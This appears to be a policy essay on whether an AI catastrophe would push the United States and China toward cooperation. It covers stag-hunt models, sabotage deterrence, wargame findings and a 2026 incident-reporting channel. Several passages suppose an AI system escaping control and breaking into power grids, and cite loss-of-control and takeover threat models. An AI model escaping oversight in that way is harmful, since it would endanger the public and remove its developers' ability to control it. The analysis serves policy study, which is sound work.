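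This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who fears that the others will leave may go after a hare, even if everyone would rather have the stag.

Washington does better by 20 if it joins rather than races when Beijing joins (20 against 0), and worse by 20 when Beijing races (−200 against −180). Joining is therefore at least as good as racing if Washington puts the chance that Beijing joins at 50% or more.

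Besides making leaders more afraid, the blackout would show them what AI can do, which could make the lead seem more valuable. If the prize for racing alone and the loss from being left behind both rise to 150, racing alone is worth 50, more than the 20 from joining. If Beijing races, joining means a loss of 250, while racing still means a loss of 180. Racing is again the best move whatever Beijing does.

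| Washington's expected score | Both join | Only Washington races | Only Beijing races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blackout | 20 | 80 | −120 | −50 |
| After it, with more fear | 20 | 0 | −200 | −180 |
| After it, with more fear and a bigger prize | 20 | 50 | −250 | −180 |

Even if the stakes rose only from 100 to 110, Washington would need to be 75% sure of Beijing's cooperation before joining became the better choice. Above 120, no amount of trust would be enough. With the stakes at 100, racing would remain the best move until the perceived risk from one racing state reached 8%, so a scare that raised it to 7% would not change the decision. The AI incidents of 2026 may have been alarming but too small to alter that decision.

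In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to ask when rival states can safely trust each other. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely if states gain more from it, lose less when the other side cheats, or gain less by cheating themselves. It is also more likely if open rivalry does everyone more harm and if each side expects the other to cooperate. A catastrophe would make open rivalry look more harmful, which favours restraint. But it could also increase the gains from cheating and the losses of the side that kept its word, and it could destroy whatever trust there was.

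### What blame does to the game

Blame can bring the race back without changing any of the scores. In the stag hunt, suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing would keep to a limit. Washington loses 68 on average by joining and 72 by racing, so it joins. Then the two governments spend a week accusing each other of lying about the blackout, and Washington's estimate falls to 40%. It now loses 112 on average by joining and 108 by racing, so it races, even though it is no less afraid of AI.

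A government can also persuade itself that only its rival is careless. Suppose this time that investigators trace the blackout to a Chinese laboratory. American officials might accept that a Chinese race carries a 10% risk but keep their old estimate of 2% for an American one. They would again value racing alone at 80, and they would still rather race than fall behind if Beijing raced. Chinese officials who blamed the accident on bad luck or American interference could reason the same way about American laboratories, and both states would then race.

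Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a formula for this extra push, which he calls the saviour premium. It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by how much safer a state thinks its own AI would be than its rival's. If Washington thinks American AI has a 90% chance of being safe and Chinese AI an 80% chance, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, as much as the whole prize in the game above. Doubling the loss would double the premium. So the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust their own side's engineers more than the other's. A disaster would give both governments a reason to believe that their own AI would be safer, and one of them might be right.

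An older model suggests that hostility also makes racers less careful. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each team minds another winning. Accusations after a disaster seem likely to increase enmity.

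They also found that teams can take bigger risks when they know how far along the others are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a corner might put it in front. This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that a more transparent race would be safer, since the effect depends on what the transparency reveals. Learning that a rival is two months ahead gives a team a reason to hurry, while proof that the rival has kept to a limit gives it a reason to do the same.

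### The claim that racing defeats itself

Some critics of racing accept nearly everything its supporters believe and still conclude that it is a mistake. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. Without that belief, there is little reason for a crash program. But if it is true, they argue, the program is dangerous for three reasons:

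- A rival that saw it coming would have good reason to attack before it succeeded.
- Anyone who lost control of the system would face something stronger than the world's armies. The advantage would also be decisive only if progress were extremely fast, which would leave very little time to learn how to control the system.
- The few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

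Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than one in nine. They infer that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

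The low threshold comes from the scores Katzke and Futerman chose, in which racing alone is only a fifth as good as joint restraint. A leader who valued a decisive lead more than joint restraint would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. They also show how a state could make the mistake of racing even if it understood the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of human extinction, but that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

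Inspections would also help by reducing the loss from being left behind. The game sets that loss at 100, but a state that caught its rival cheating within weeks could resume its own program and lose much less. If the loss were 75, joining would be the best move after the blackout whatever Beijing did, since even if Beijing raced, the total loss would be 175 from joining and 180 from not joining. Fast detection might therefore matter more than good intentions, at least while the prize stayed at 100.

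Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar view in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the scores a supporter of racing might have in mind, which form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 if both race and 0 for being left behind. They lower the score if both race to 1, because speed increases several dangers, including misuse, loss of control and nuclear war. They lower the score for racing alone to 3, because a small lead may not bring domination and a rival could steal the leading model. They raise the score for joint restraint to 5, because an agreement could remove much of the danger and perhaps some of the mistrust.

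The result is a stag hunt in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is at least one-third likely to restrain itself. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. Racing is never the worse choice until the last change is made, so a reader who doubts that the two governments could reach a useful agreement has no reason to accept the final table. A disaster that damaged relations would add to those doubts.

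Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nobody can be certain that a rival state will race, and that a state which starts racing makes its rival more likely to do so. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race. They also argue that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and that these tests are of little use to a laboratory under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them. This point is especially relevant after an accident.

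### The case for racing

In the stag hunt, it is rational for a government to race if it thinks its rival will probably race. If the United States slowed down after the blackout and China did not, China would be stronger and the world hardly any safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner adds that a lead can give a laboratory time for safety work. A laboratory seven months ahead can spend three months testing a dangerous model, but one that is two weeks ahead can't. Supporters of racing also say that researchers need the most capable models to learn how to control them, so slowing the whole field would slow safety work too. After the blackout, they could also argue that engineers hunting a runaway system would want a model at least as good as that system.

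Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name three dangers of a race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026): losing it, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They see several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then either make Beijing accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. A disaster that cut power to hospitals might make a president more willing to give up three months of that lead for testing, unless he thought the disaster had shown how badly he needed the lead.

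Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the subject, as finding that claims of a race for lasting dominance come almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Washington has allowed exports of some powerful AI chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Beijing is more likely to agree to a limit than many Americans suppose. China's reaction to Claude Mythos is a reason for caution, since it included both a rush to build equivalent tools and new official attention to loss of control.

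Tan replies, much more bleakly, that states will race even though they know the danger. In his model, someone is going to deploy advanced AI, and if it escapes control, both states suffer equally. Suppose the prize is 100, deploying costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000. The state that deploys first can expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. The state that waits while its rival deploys can expect −200, so deploying is better by 70. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both figures would fall by 1,800, and deploying would still be better by 70.

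The size of the disaster does not affect the choice between racing and waiting, because waiting protects nobody from it. Tan calls the range of cases in which states go ahead despite an expected loss the "suicide region". He concludes that warning shots will not slow the race, since they do not change the value of winning it. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, arguing that a state that held its fire during the Cold War survived, while a state that holds back in a race for AI can lose its sovereignty and still share in any catastrophe.

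Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. He acknowledges this and describes his model as one of a race already under way. In the two-state game, the assumption sets the chance that Beijing joins at zero. When both states can still hold back, the danger of a catastrophe affects the choice between joining and racing. After the blackout, with the prize at 100, raising the harm from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 1,250 would make joining at least as good as racing whatever the rival did. By Tan's account, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, who modelled the choice before a race begins, likewise found that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

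If both models are sound, the effect of a catastrophe would depend partly on when it happened. A blackout several years before anyone was close to superintelligence would leave time for talks. If each government thought the other was a month from deploying it, Tan's model would be more accurate.

Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. Sharing would weaken the incentive to race by lowering both the gain from racing alone and the loss from being left behind. But a state that had just become dominant could break its promise to share, and no other state would be strong enough to stop it. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that no realistic promise can outweigh a state's fear for its survival.

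### Sabotage

The game allows each state to join or to race, but a state that feared falling behind could also sabotage its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this possibility already restrains the great powers. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. If a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps or loses control of the system. Each state therefore expects its rivals to disable any project that threatens them.

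Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying on a laboratory's messages and devices. The next step is covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They want the great powers to agree on what each step means, to build data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections that can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services.

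In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. In the worst version, the blackout has raised the stakes to 150. If a lone racer faced a 50% chance that its rival would destroy the project, the expected prize and the expected loss would both fall to 75, and joining would be the best move whatever the other state did. The calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage leads to war, which could easily be worse than any outcome in the table.

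An accident could upset this standoff in several ways. Training an AI model is unpredictable even when nothing has gone wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage for the saboteur because the damage can pass for ordinary failure. The same unpredictability means that an ordinary failure can be mistaken for sabotage. The blackout would be especially confusing because attacking data centres' power supply is one of the steps on the ladder. If the grid failure also took American AI laboratories offline, officials in Washington might suspect that Beijing had just carried out the threat. Attribution, already difficult, would be harder if both governments expected to be attacked in this way.

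The blackout would also give each state a stronger motive for sabotage. Once a laboratory had lost control of one system, its rivals would have little reason to trust it with the next. Rendall and colleagues point out that many policymakers now dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this complacency, though dangerous, makes a preventive attack less likely. A catastrophe would end that complacency. Because even a system's makers don't fully understand it, a saboteur could damage the safeguards along with the model and cause the accident the sabotage was meant to prevent.

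An accident might persuade both governments to accept inspections they had refused before, and Hendrycks and colleagues think inspections would make the standoff more stable. But this kind of deterrence works only if each side already knows what the other will attack and why. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on an escalation ladder, so they would be trying to negotiate one during the crisis.

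Critics also doubt that the standoff would last without an accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI improves partly through better algorithms and chips, which no attack on a data centre can undo. Laboratories may also get much better at resisting hackers. If covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a government might misjudge what a building contained and strike the wrong one. They still think deterrence might buy time for safety work and negotiations, but leave open whether states should pursue it.

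Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless from outside. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues show how far fear can push a government by citing the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

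### What players did in Intelligence Rising

No state has yet faced the choice in these models, but people have role-played it. In the exercise Intelligence Rising, teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as large technology companies, all trying to develop transformative AI. Each turn, they choose policies and decide how to use their research effort, and they can keep some of their actions secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

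The players mostly raced. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, usually by cyberattack and sometimes with armed force, to stop it from deploying its most advanced system. In a few games, someone used nuclear weapons. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator sometimes asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the final system a chance to delay for safety. No team took it, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

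Smaller harms from AI came up repeatedly during play, and governments tended to respond to the last problem while the companies moved on to the next. This fits the two-state game, where a modest scare doesn't change the best move. But good outcomes almost always involved coordination between rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that success depends on an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. In the two-state game, such a guarantee would reduce the loss from being left behind.

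There are good reasons not to treat these games as forecasts. The three facilitators helped design the exercise and wrote up the results, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They decided many outcomes by judgement or by rolling dice. The rules set targets that teams had to meet to win, and the designers intended companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early. Most of the games took place in Britain, the United States or online, often with players who already knew one another. Few if any players had held the offices they played.

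The exercise also ends, so a team that cheats on the last turn faces no consequences, whereas real governments have to keep dealing with each other. This probably makes the players look more treacherous than officials would be. They probably also look more reckless, since none of them could lose a real city. The facilitators looked for patterns that recurred across games and did not run matched games with and without a disaster, so their evidence is more useful for understanding how people behave once a race has begun than for judging whether a catastrophe could stop one.

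## Cooperating on accidents while competing on everything else

The teams in Intelligence Rising rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one usually planned to cheat. Governments that distrust each other as much as those teams did can still agree on something smaller, such as a promise to warn each other about accidents.

Compartmentalized cooperation means that rivals cooperate on one narrow danger while competing over everything else. After the blackout, for example, American engineers might tell Chinese engineers how to shut down the escaped system while both governments kept building stronger ones. Joint control, by contrast, would restrict building stronger systems. Détente is a general easing of tension that may cover trade, travel and weapons.

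In May 1972, at the height of détente, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to review complaints. Détente was over by early 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, but the agreement stayed in force. Officers from both navies kept discussing near-collisions while their governments built new missiles.

### Why rivals might want an accident channel

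Neither government would have to give up much to set up a line for reporting AI accidents, because it doesn't limit what anyone builds. The leading state keeps its lead, and the other can go on trying to catch up. The line also requires less trust, since Washington only has to believe that one message is probably true, whereas in the two-state game it had to believe that Beijing would keep a promise for years.

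Chinese specialists who commented around the Beijing summit of May 2026 mostly wanted something this modest. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views, which are not official policy. Xiao Qian thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports, but only on equal terms. She wrote that China would not join a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined.

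A warning could help prevent the mistake that Xiao describes. Suppose Chinese investigators have traced the blackout to American machines and think an accident and an attack equally likely, so that 100 such cases would include 50 of each. After an accident, Washington sends a prompt alert with technical details in 40 of the 50 cases. After an attack, it sends a false alert in only 10 of the 50, because Chinese engineers could check the details and catch the lie. Of the 50 alerts that Beijing receives, 40 are honest, so an alert should raise its estimate of the chance that the blackout was an accident from 50% to 80%.

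If no alert comes, the chance of an accident falls to 20%, since only 10 of the 50 silent cases are accidents. Once a channel exists, the other side expects a message, so a government that says nothing looks guilty, even if it is silent only because a company hasn't told it what happened. If Washington learned of accidents in time to report just 20 of the 50 accidents, an alert would raise the chance of an accident to only 67%, and silence would lower it to 43%. The usefulness of an accident line between governments therefore depends on how much each government knows about its own laboratories.

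### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI before any serious incident. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to open a dialogue, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

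The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or project, and two years passed before the governments agreed to resume them. But in November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could check whether the other complied, but neither is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision anyway, which helps explain why they could agree.

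After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in the dialogue and concentrated on chips. He and Xi agreed to a trade truce that autumn. They held their next summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor.

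The Chinese government announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but it gave no agenda. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps leaders reach an agreement, but it is much less useful to an official who must decide quickly whether the agreement covers an event.

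Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they did not happen for four months, after a summer of accusations over Claude Code and Kimi K3. In September he and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade at the same meeting (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Days later Xi came to Washington, and the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, puts these seventh of eight. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

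On 10 November, before leaving for the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the US and China would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to a definition of compartmentalized cooperation, and his government both competed and cooperated the following week.

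On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres in other countries. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent time on it abroad, and the new limits were meant to make that harder. Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them as China built up its own supply. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI.

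Trump and Xi met on Thursday 19 November, and Trump opposed global rules on AI. On Friday Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne reported that in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. So he treated AI incidents as a reason both to talk to China and to stay ahead of it.

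### What remains undecided

The American and Chinese governments have described their agreements differently, and the difference was largest in Shenzhen.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments, with no stated agenda |
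| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should stay under human control, with nothing on military decisions |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of Shenzhen, reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI. This doesn't contradict Bessent, but the military pledge rests on his word, and he first said it covered any military decision, then only major operations. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer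 is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued that day promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department responsible. Trump and Xi did talk about AI in Shenzhen, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks on Friday mention a formal session of the dialogue.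 Officials may have met without announcing it.

Even less is public about the incident channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Public statements did not specify how serious an incident had to be, who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced a duty to reply, so an American official who sent a warning during the blackout might not know whether anyone in Beijing had read it.

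### How an incident channel could work

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, had sketched answers to some of these questions after the Beijing summit. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary line for sharing technical facts about incidents between the two countries. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance, would not count.

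Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the line with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI already deals with the leading American laboratories, and the State Department hosts the American end of a similar nuclear line with Russia. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they think military channels are more likely to close when relations worsen. They also want the two ends to exchange routine messages in quiet times, so that the staff know the procedure and each other.

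Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its AI system has got into power companies in the United States and China. The laboratory tells CAISI, which sends Beijing a description of the system, the software flaws it is using and the commands that seem to stop it. Chinese engineers check their own networks and send back what they find. Neither side uses the line to argue about fault. Karson and Koh leave attribution and intelligence to other channels, because accusations would soon crowd out almost everything else on the line. An alert about an out-of-control system would still identify its owner, but only as technical information, without accusing anyone of intending harm.

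If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, a message like this might have kept Chinese investigators from guessing that an American agency was responsible. But Karson and Koh would exclude attacks that are clearly the work of a hostile state, and in the first hours of a blackout nobody would know whether a hostile state had caused it. The two governments would need to use the line until they had good evidence of a state attack, but Karson and Koh do not spell out such a rule. They also acknowledge that both countries are poorly equipped to collect domestic incident reports. Karson and Koh would open the line anyway, because the risks are growing quickly and improving domestic reporting could take too long.

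The line is inexpensive to set up, but sending an alert over it can also harm the sender. If the alert describes a software flaw that the sender's own power companies have not yet fixed, a rival could use it to break into their systems. A laboratory may not want its government to send abroad what amounts to a confession that lawyers could later use against it. Governments could partly solve these problems by sending only what a defender needs and protecting companies that report quickly, but these arrangements would be much harder to work out during a blackout than before one.

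### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China already have crisis lines, and their record is poor. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence picked the wrong building, killing three Chinese journalists. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered, and a week passed before President Jiang Zemin spoke to Bill Clinton. By then crowds had attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. Clinton had apologised in public, but many Chinese people thought the bombing was deliberate.

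In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans, who had made an emergency landing on the island. Nobody answered the hotline this time either, but diplomats settled the dispute peacefully after 11 days with a carefully worded letter of regret.

The Defense Telephone Link, a separate line between the two defence ministries, has been no more dependable. Karson and Koh report that China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. On the day an American fighter shot the balloon down, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. Even when both sides are willing, a call requires 48 hours' notice, and by then a president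 would probably have made his most important decisions about the blackout.

The phone lines worked each time, but Chinese leaders chose not to answer, or had not yet agreed on what to say. In 2023 China's defence ministry said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for a call. Some Chinese officials also argue that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. On that view, refusing a call is a way to make the other side more careful.

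Civilian hosts would not remove this problem. The line that nobody answered in 1999 connected governments, not armies, while the 1972 naval agreement, which officers ran, lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Routine may matter more than who runs the channel. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 and have exchanged standard notices about missile launches and inspections ever since. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. According to the Kremlin, it had warned the United States through the centres about 30 minutes earlier. Relations were the worst in decades, but the officers did not need a president's permission to contact the Americans.

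An AI alert might also give the receiver a better reason to answer the call. In 1999 the bombs had already fallen, and Jiang could expect only an apology. If an escaped system were still shutting down Chinese power stations, a call that might explain how to stop it would be worth taking even from an enemy. The channel therefore seems more likely to work while the damage is spreading than afterwards, when the two sides would be discussing who was to blame.

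### Did incidents or the trade truce bring them to the table?

People who expect a catastrophe to unite rivals can take some encouragement from 2026. The AI model Mythos alarmed officials in the United States and China, and five weeks later the two presidents agreed to talk about AI. Bessent mentioned Mythos in the interview where he announced a protocol. By September he was discussing a more specific danger, AI agents that escape control, and a more specific remedy, an emergency hotline, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

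But every step came out of a meeting between the presidents or preparations for one. Geneva followed the San Francisco summit, and the nuclear understanding came from Lima, well before Mythos. In September the AI talks took place inside the trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A leader who has promised a successful summit needs things to announce, and an incident channel is easy to agree to. That seems to be part of the reason it was on the list, as it was for the pandas.

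The trade truce can't be the whole explanation, because it began in the autumn of 2025 and the presidents did not agree to resume AI talks until the following May. In Geneva, good relations without an alarming model had produced a conversation but no incident channel. Most likely, the truce made an agreement possible, and Mythos, followed by the summer's incidents, helped determine what it was about. This fits Kelman's finding that disasters speed up diplomacy already under way. Nobody knows what effect Mythos would have had without a truce, when many people in Washington might have seen it mainly as a weapon to keep from China.

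Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. Trump said that he and Xi had talked in Beijing about how far ahead the Americans were. If each side thinks the other entered talks out of weakness, each may expect to gain more by waiting, which would make it hard to agree on anything beyond an exchange of warnings.

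The race did not slow. In July, Chinese commentators predicted that American chip limits would push Chinese companies to rely on their own technology, and in November Washington tightened the limits again. A defender of compartmentalized cooperation would reply that the chip limits and the incident channel were never supposed to affect each other, and that the approach succeeded because both stayed in place through the same week in Shenzhen.

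### Would the channel survive many deaths?

Nobody died in the incidents of 2026, but in 1999 three deaths were enough to silence the line for a week. After a blackout that killed thousands, American and Chinese leaders would both face furious citizens. A Chinese official who was talking to the Americans every hour might later have to justify those conversations. If Beijing had already accused the United States of an attack, using a line reserved for accidents would weaken the accusation.

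Secrecy would help, since a government can denounce a rival in public while its engineers quietly exchange technical notes. The staff would also need authority to act before their leaders had agreed on a position. The two governments could decide in advance that staff on each side must confirm receipt of any alert and answer a short list of technical questions without asking permission. This rule would require very little of either government in a quiet year. In a crisis, it would let Chinese engineers reply before anyone had decided whether a reply would look weak.

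The players in RAND's exercises thought that Washington could not seek China's help while mobilising against it. This is a problem for compartmentalized cooperation, which depends on keeping work on a shared danger separate from other disputes. Washington could probably share repair instructions while accusing a Chinese laboratory of negligence, but hardly while sending aircraft carriers towards Taiwan. A channel for sharing such information seems fairly likely to survive anger over an accident if the two sides have used it regularly, but unlikely to survive a belief that the other government meant to kill.

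### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of a small agreement often hope it will lead to a larger one. Limits on missiles followed the 1963 hotline and test ban, but only after nine more years of missile building, so the sequence doesn't prove that one agreement caused the next. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has a more practical plan for AI, which is to extend the nuclear understanding to other nuclear powers and develop it into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Karson and Koh also want their line to be open to wider use later. Its staff would at least develop shared definitions and some experience of how honest the other side is, which no AI organisation can now offer the two governments.

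Small agreements can also make larger ones seem unnecessary. In the stag hunt after the blackout, leaders put the chance of a further catastrophe at 10% if one state races and 18% if both do. If the channel leads them to believe that warnings would stop a quarter of these disasters, their estimates fall to 7.5% and 13.5%. A state that races alone now expects 100 − 75 = 25, more than the 20 it would get if both joined a limit. If the other state races, joining is worth −175 and racing −135. Racing is therefore again the best move whatever the other state does.

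The channel leaves each government better off by 45 if the two would have raced anyway, because racing becomes less dangerous, but worse off by 155 if they would otherwise have agreed on a limit. A telephone line alone would probably not reduce the danger by a quarter, but leaders need only believe that accidents have become manageable to choose racing over a limit.

In late 2026 there was little for the channel to replace, because Trump had rejected global rules and Beijing had not offered to halt its program. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) had concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Under those conditions, a channel that might prevent a war over a mistake is worth having, even if it does not slow AI development.

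The risk that cooperation on accidents would replace broader limits would be greatest in the weeks after a catastrophe, when frightened leaders might consider limits they had always refused. A president who didn't want limits could announce more staff for the incident channel and a faster line to Beijing, and many people would accept that as a serious response. Negotiators who wanted more than that would need a draft of the larger agreement ready beforehand.
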